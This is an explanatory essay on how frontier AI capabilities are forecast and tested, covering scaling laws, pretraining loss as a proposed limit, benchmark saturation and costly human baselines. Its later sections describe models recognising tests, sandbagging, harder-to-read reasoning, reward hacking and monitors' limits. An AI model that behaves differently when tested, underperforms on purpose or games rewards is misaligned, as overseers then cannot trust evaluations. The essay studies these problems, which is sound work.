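Here *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from small training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper, which made these curves well known, left out *E* and put *b* at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting such a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power.

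### What scale predicts badly

A developer can't tell from loss whether the next model will be able to break into hospital networks. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an example of a skill whose earlier trend reversed. Larger models had been getting worse at judging whether a bet was sensible when it happened to turn out badly, but GPT-4 did very well.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the word *emergent* for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. In arithmetic, for example, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and then 99%, its score goes from 0.1%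 to 3%, 35% and 90%.

This explanation is less reassuring about safety than it may sound, because a cyberattack also succeeds or fails as a whole. An attacker who gets nine of ten steps right may still fail to get in. Testers who score each step separately can anticipate the leap, provided they know what the steps are.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores directly, some using computing power or release date and others using a general measure of ability. For early 2026 they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified for agents with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents. The best published score at about that time was 80.9%, fairly close to the forecast for the best agents. But the 33-point difference between the two forecasts comes from elicitation, so a developer who can't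 tell how well its testers elicit today's model will have the same doubt about the next one.

Capability trends also change abruptly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's capability index, which had risen along a nearly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview. That model scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, a gain that would have taken about six months at the old rate.

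### OpenAI's case for loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. Developers could agree on a level of loss and promise not to go below it until they could better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not specify the level or the standard of monitoring.

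Loss avoids several problems that spoil other tests. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach a perfect score, whereas Pachocki reports that loss has stayed informative. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them an early warning. Measuring it also requires no human baseline or expert grader, because the correct next word is already in the text.

Pachocki also links levels of loss to abilities. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, was the first OpenAI model to benefit much from reasoning in writing, and major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came at losses below 0.8. The differences in prediction are small. If the figures are averages per token, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, gives it about 47%.

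The links between a model's loss and its capabilities are easier to see afterwards than to predict. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki has now made a forecast of sorts. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that his post tells readers to expect further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7.

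Developers can more easily estimate when new abilities will appear than what they will be. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. An unreleased OpenAI model from November already had a loss of 0.732. At that pace, OpenAI would enter the range in about two and a half months and leave it in four. Its testers could plan for the date, but they wouldn't know whether to prepare for new abilities in biology, hacking or something else.

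### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. The table compares loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported by 凤凰网. Each company measures loss on its own data, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

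| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Claude models have nearly equal losses, but the last scores more than 10 points above the first. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a much lower score, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic chose the index and was using it to support its own argument, but o3 also scores higher on Epoch AI's public index, at 147.1 compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, and the 90% intervals don't overlap.

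Later training also explains why models improved so much while pretraining barely improved. Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much of recent progress would remain if loss were capped. Ivanov fits a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's index score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall (interval from 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which is uncertain, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would probably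 also put more effort into later training once pretraining was off limits, which would weaken the cap's effect.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could deliberately make their loss look worse without harming the finished product, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could be as capable as any other. By contrast, a company that wants a lower score on a capability index has to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

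The third drawback is that a cap could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments that could have such flaws.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's view that loss usually sets "a lower bound" on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Even the lower bound is loose, because a low loss makes broad competence likely but can't demonstrate a particular skill the way one successful attack can.

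### How long a benchmark lasts

Benchmarks stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum, even while loss keeps falling. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, stayed useful for several years. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there was little room for further improvement. ARC-AGI-3 stayed useful for a much shorter time. The best models scored under 1% when ARC Prize released it in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

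If a test contains tasks that take people between 1 and 32 hours, it spans five doublings in task length. When the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every seven months, such a test would have covered about three years of progress. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it covers 18 months. If the test takes nine months to build, half of those 18 months pass before anyone can use it. METR and Epoch AI had this problem with MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that models seem to have partly saturated during its development.

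The same thing has happened in security. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that Armadin's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with help from extra training and human experts. Armadin sells attack testing, so it benefits when customers distrust public benchmarks. But the Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, similarly warned in 2026 that tests meant to be challenging for years are "saturated in months".

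Progress has also been fastest where testing is easiest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted growth curves to four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, all of which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The fourth gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it didn't speed up, though there was less early data to compare with. Models therefore first saturate the tests that are easy to write and mark, leaving developers with abilities that are harder to check.

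### The cost of longer tasks

Longer tasks keep a test useful for longer, but timing people on them is expensive. In early 2026, Lawrence Chan, then a METR researcher, estimated that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. After three doublings in task length, which take about 11 months at the current rate, each task would be 256 hours long. The same exercise would then take 25,600 hours and, at the same hourly cost, more than $8 million.

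These figures are low in one respect, because METR uses only the times of successful attempts. If half the people fail, it has to hire twice as many to get the same number of times. Long tasks also need unusually skilled people.

Large AI companies could easily afford to time people on tasks this long, but the work would still take months. Someone working 40 hours a week needs more than six weeks for a 256-hour task. A task of about 625 hours takes 3.6 months, which is how long the models' horizon takes to double. At that length or longer, a developer that relied on timing people would be measuring each model against tasks it began timing at least one doubling earlier. If the leading models can now complete a week's work and the trend continues, their horizon will reach 625 hours in about 14 months.

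Testers can avoid much of the delay by having experts or models estimate how long a task would take, as METR already does for many of its longest tasks. They would then lose the main advantage of a time horizon, which is that a real person has done the work. They could check the estimates on short tasks but would have to assume the method also works on tasks nobody has finished.

### When the tester knows less than the model

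A grader who understands a subject less well than the model does may reject a correct answer or accept a persuasive wrong one. The experiments described earlier, in which weak teachers recovered much of a hidden ability, used problems with known answers. In open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction, graders may have no answer to check against for years.

Stronger models may also be better at recognising tests. In 2025, Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues trained probes on 15 open-weight models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. They reported that the internal signals separating tests from real use grew stronger with model size, following a power law. A 2026 study by Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in closed models. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model was the best at spotting tests. But newer models also differ in their training, so this comparison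 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Anthropic's December figures include automated audit scores for misaligned behaviour in four of its recent models, with lower scores being better. The scores improved steadily with the strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness of the four, and 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan treats the evidence as preliminary partly for that reason. The model may behave better, or it may more often recognise that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness raises the same doubt about low scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

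Testers may also see less of how a model reached its answer. OpenAI has found that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Testers get much of their evidence on sandbagging from reading models' written reasoning, so these trends threaten one of their best sources. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve too. Better monitors may catch actions that are plainly out of bounds, such as breaking out of a sandbox, but they help less with a deliberate mistake that looks exactly like an accidental one.

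### What gets easier

Some parts of testing become simpler as models improve. GPT-4 Turbo needed Google's specially built scaffold to do well on buffer overflows. Recent models can plan their work and correct many of their mistakes, so they rely less on specialized scaffolds. METR didn't find a significant difference between its general-purpose scaffold and the coding products Claude Code and Codex.

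GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed greatly depending on the setup, so testers still need a sensible one. But two general settings were enough to fix the setup, whereas Google's researchers had to design tools for one kind of task. Better models may therefore make a good setup easier to find, even if a bad one still ruins the result.

Newer models also need fewer tokens to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that in April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that by December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. A developer can therefore use fewer tokens to confirm an ability already seen in an earlier model. This doesn't help much with finding a new model's limit, because newer models also make better use of large token budgets.

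Models can also take over some of the testers' work. They already search records for reward hacking and flag broken tasks, and they could build replica networks or write thousands of variations on a problem. They are less useful for deciding what is worth testing. METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and found none of the results useful. Models may also share blind spots. If a model can't come up with a certain kind of attack, the tests it writes for a similar model may not cover that attack. Using models from different companies would reduce this risk, but many of them learn from the same public text.

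### Proofs that a computer can check

In some fields, testers don't need to know as much as the model. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, but that is much easier than finding the proof or checking it by hand.

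Correct proofs of open problems and working attacks on real software are about the best evidence of ability a developer could hope for. An open problem has no answer key to leak, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how lenient the grader is. Working attacks have a similar advantage.

Unsolved math problems still only set lower bounds on a model's ability. Lean can confirm a proof that a model has found, but when a model finds none, Lean has nothing to check. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have stopped too early, or the statement may be false. There is also no human baseline for an unsolved problem. A model that fails to prove P ≠ NP has done no worse than any mathematician who has tried, so its failure doesn't show how capable it is.

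Open problems are also hard to reuse as tests, because once someone publishes a solution, later models may have been trained on it. Testers can avoid this by giving several models the same new batch of problems at once, which allows a fair comparison at that time. But a model's success in mathematics may not carry over to work in which no program can check the steps. A developer couldn't use the proof of VP ≠ VNP to decide whether the same model can guide a novice through growing a virus.

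### Chan's forecast for 2027

Chan predicted in early 2026 that, if progress continued at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models by mid-2027. Chan meant "rule out" in the practical sense that developers had long relied on, where a low enough score on a relevant test made it reasonable to conclude that a model was far from dangerous. Benchmarks could never rule out a capability in the strict sense, because failing one doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

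In that practical sense, the forecast has largely come true early for two fields. The hardest security tasks in AISI's set are no longer hard enough to show the best models' limits, and METR couldn't find an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5. Some tests are still difficult, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest security challenges. But OpenAI had by then judged the model Critical on other evidence, so those failures couldn't have justified a lower rating.

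Biology is the best counterexample so far. OpenAI's tests of biological prediction were new in 2026, and its models score below the thresholds and change little from one generation to the next. If that continues, the tests could still be in use in mid-2027. But their value depends on whether an expert building a new weapon would need the skills they measure, and OpenAI hasn't established that. The tests could therefore fail Chan's standard even if no model ever saturates them.

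The forecast also covers only the leading models. A smaller model that scores far below an older one already judged safe will still be easy to clear in 2027, and such models make up a large share of releases. The forecast doesn't cover tests that don't exist yet, either. Developers could build harder ones, but judging by the arithmetic on human baselines, each would probably cost more and stay useful for less time than the one before.

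Chan also points out that if models keep getting better, some will have the dangerous abilities, and an accurate test will detect them rather than rule them out. The failure to rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra looked at first like a limit of the tests, but within weeks OpenAI's experts had watched the model break out of a browser's protections. A developer that treats every inconclusive result as a measurement problem may spend months refining its tests when it should be strengthening its safeguards.
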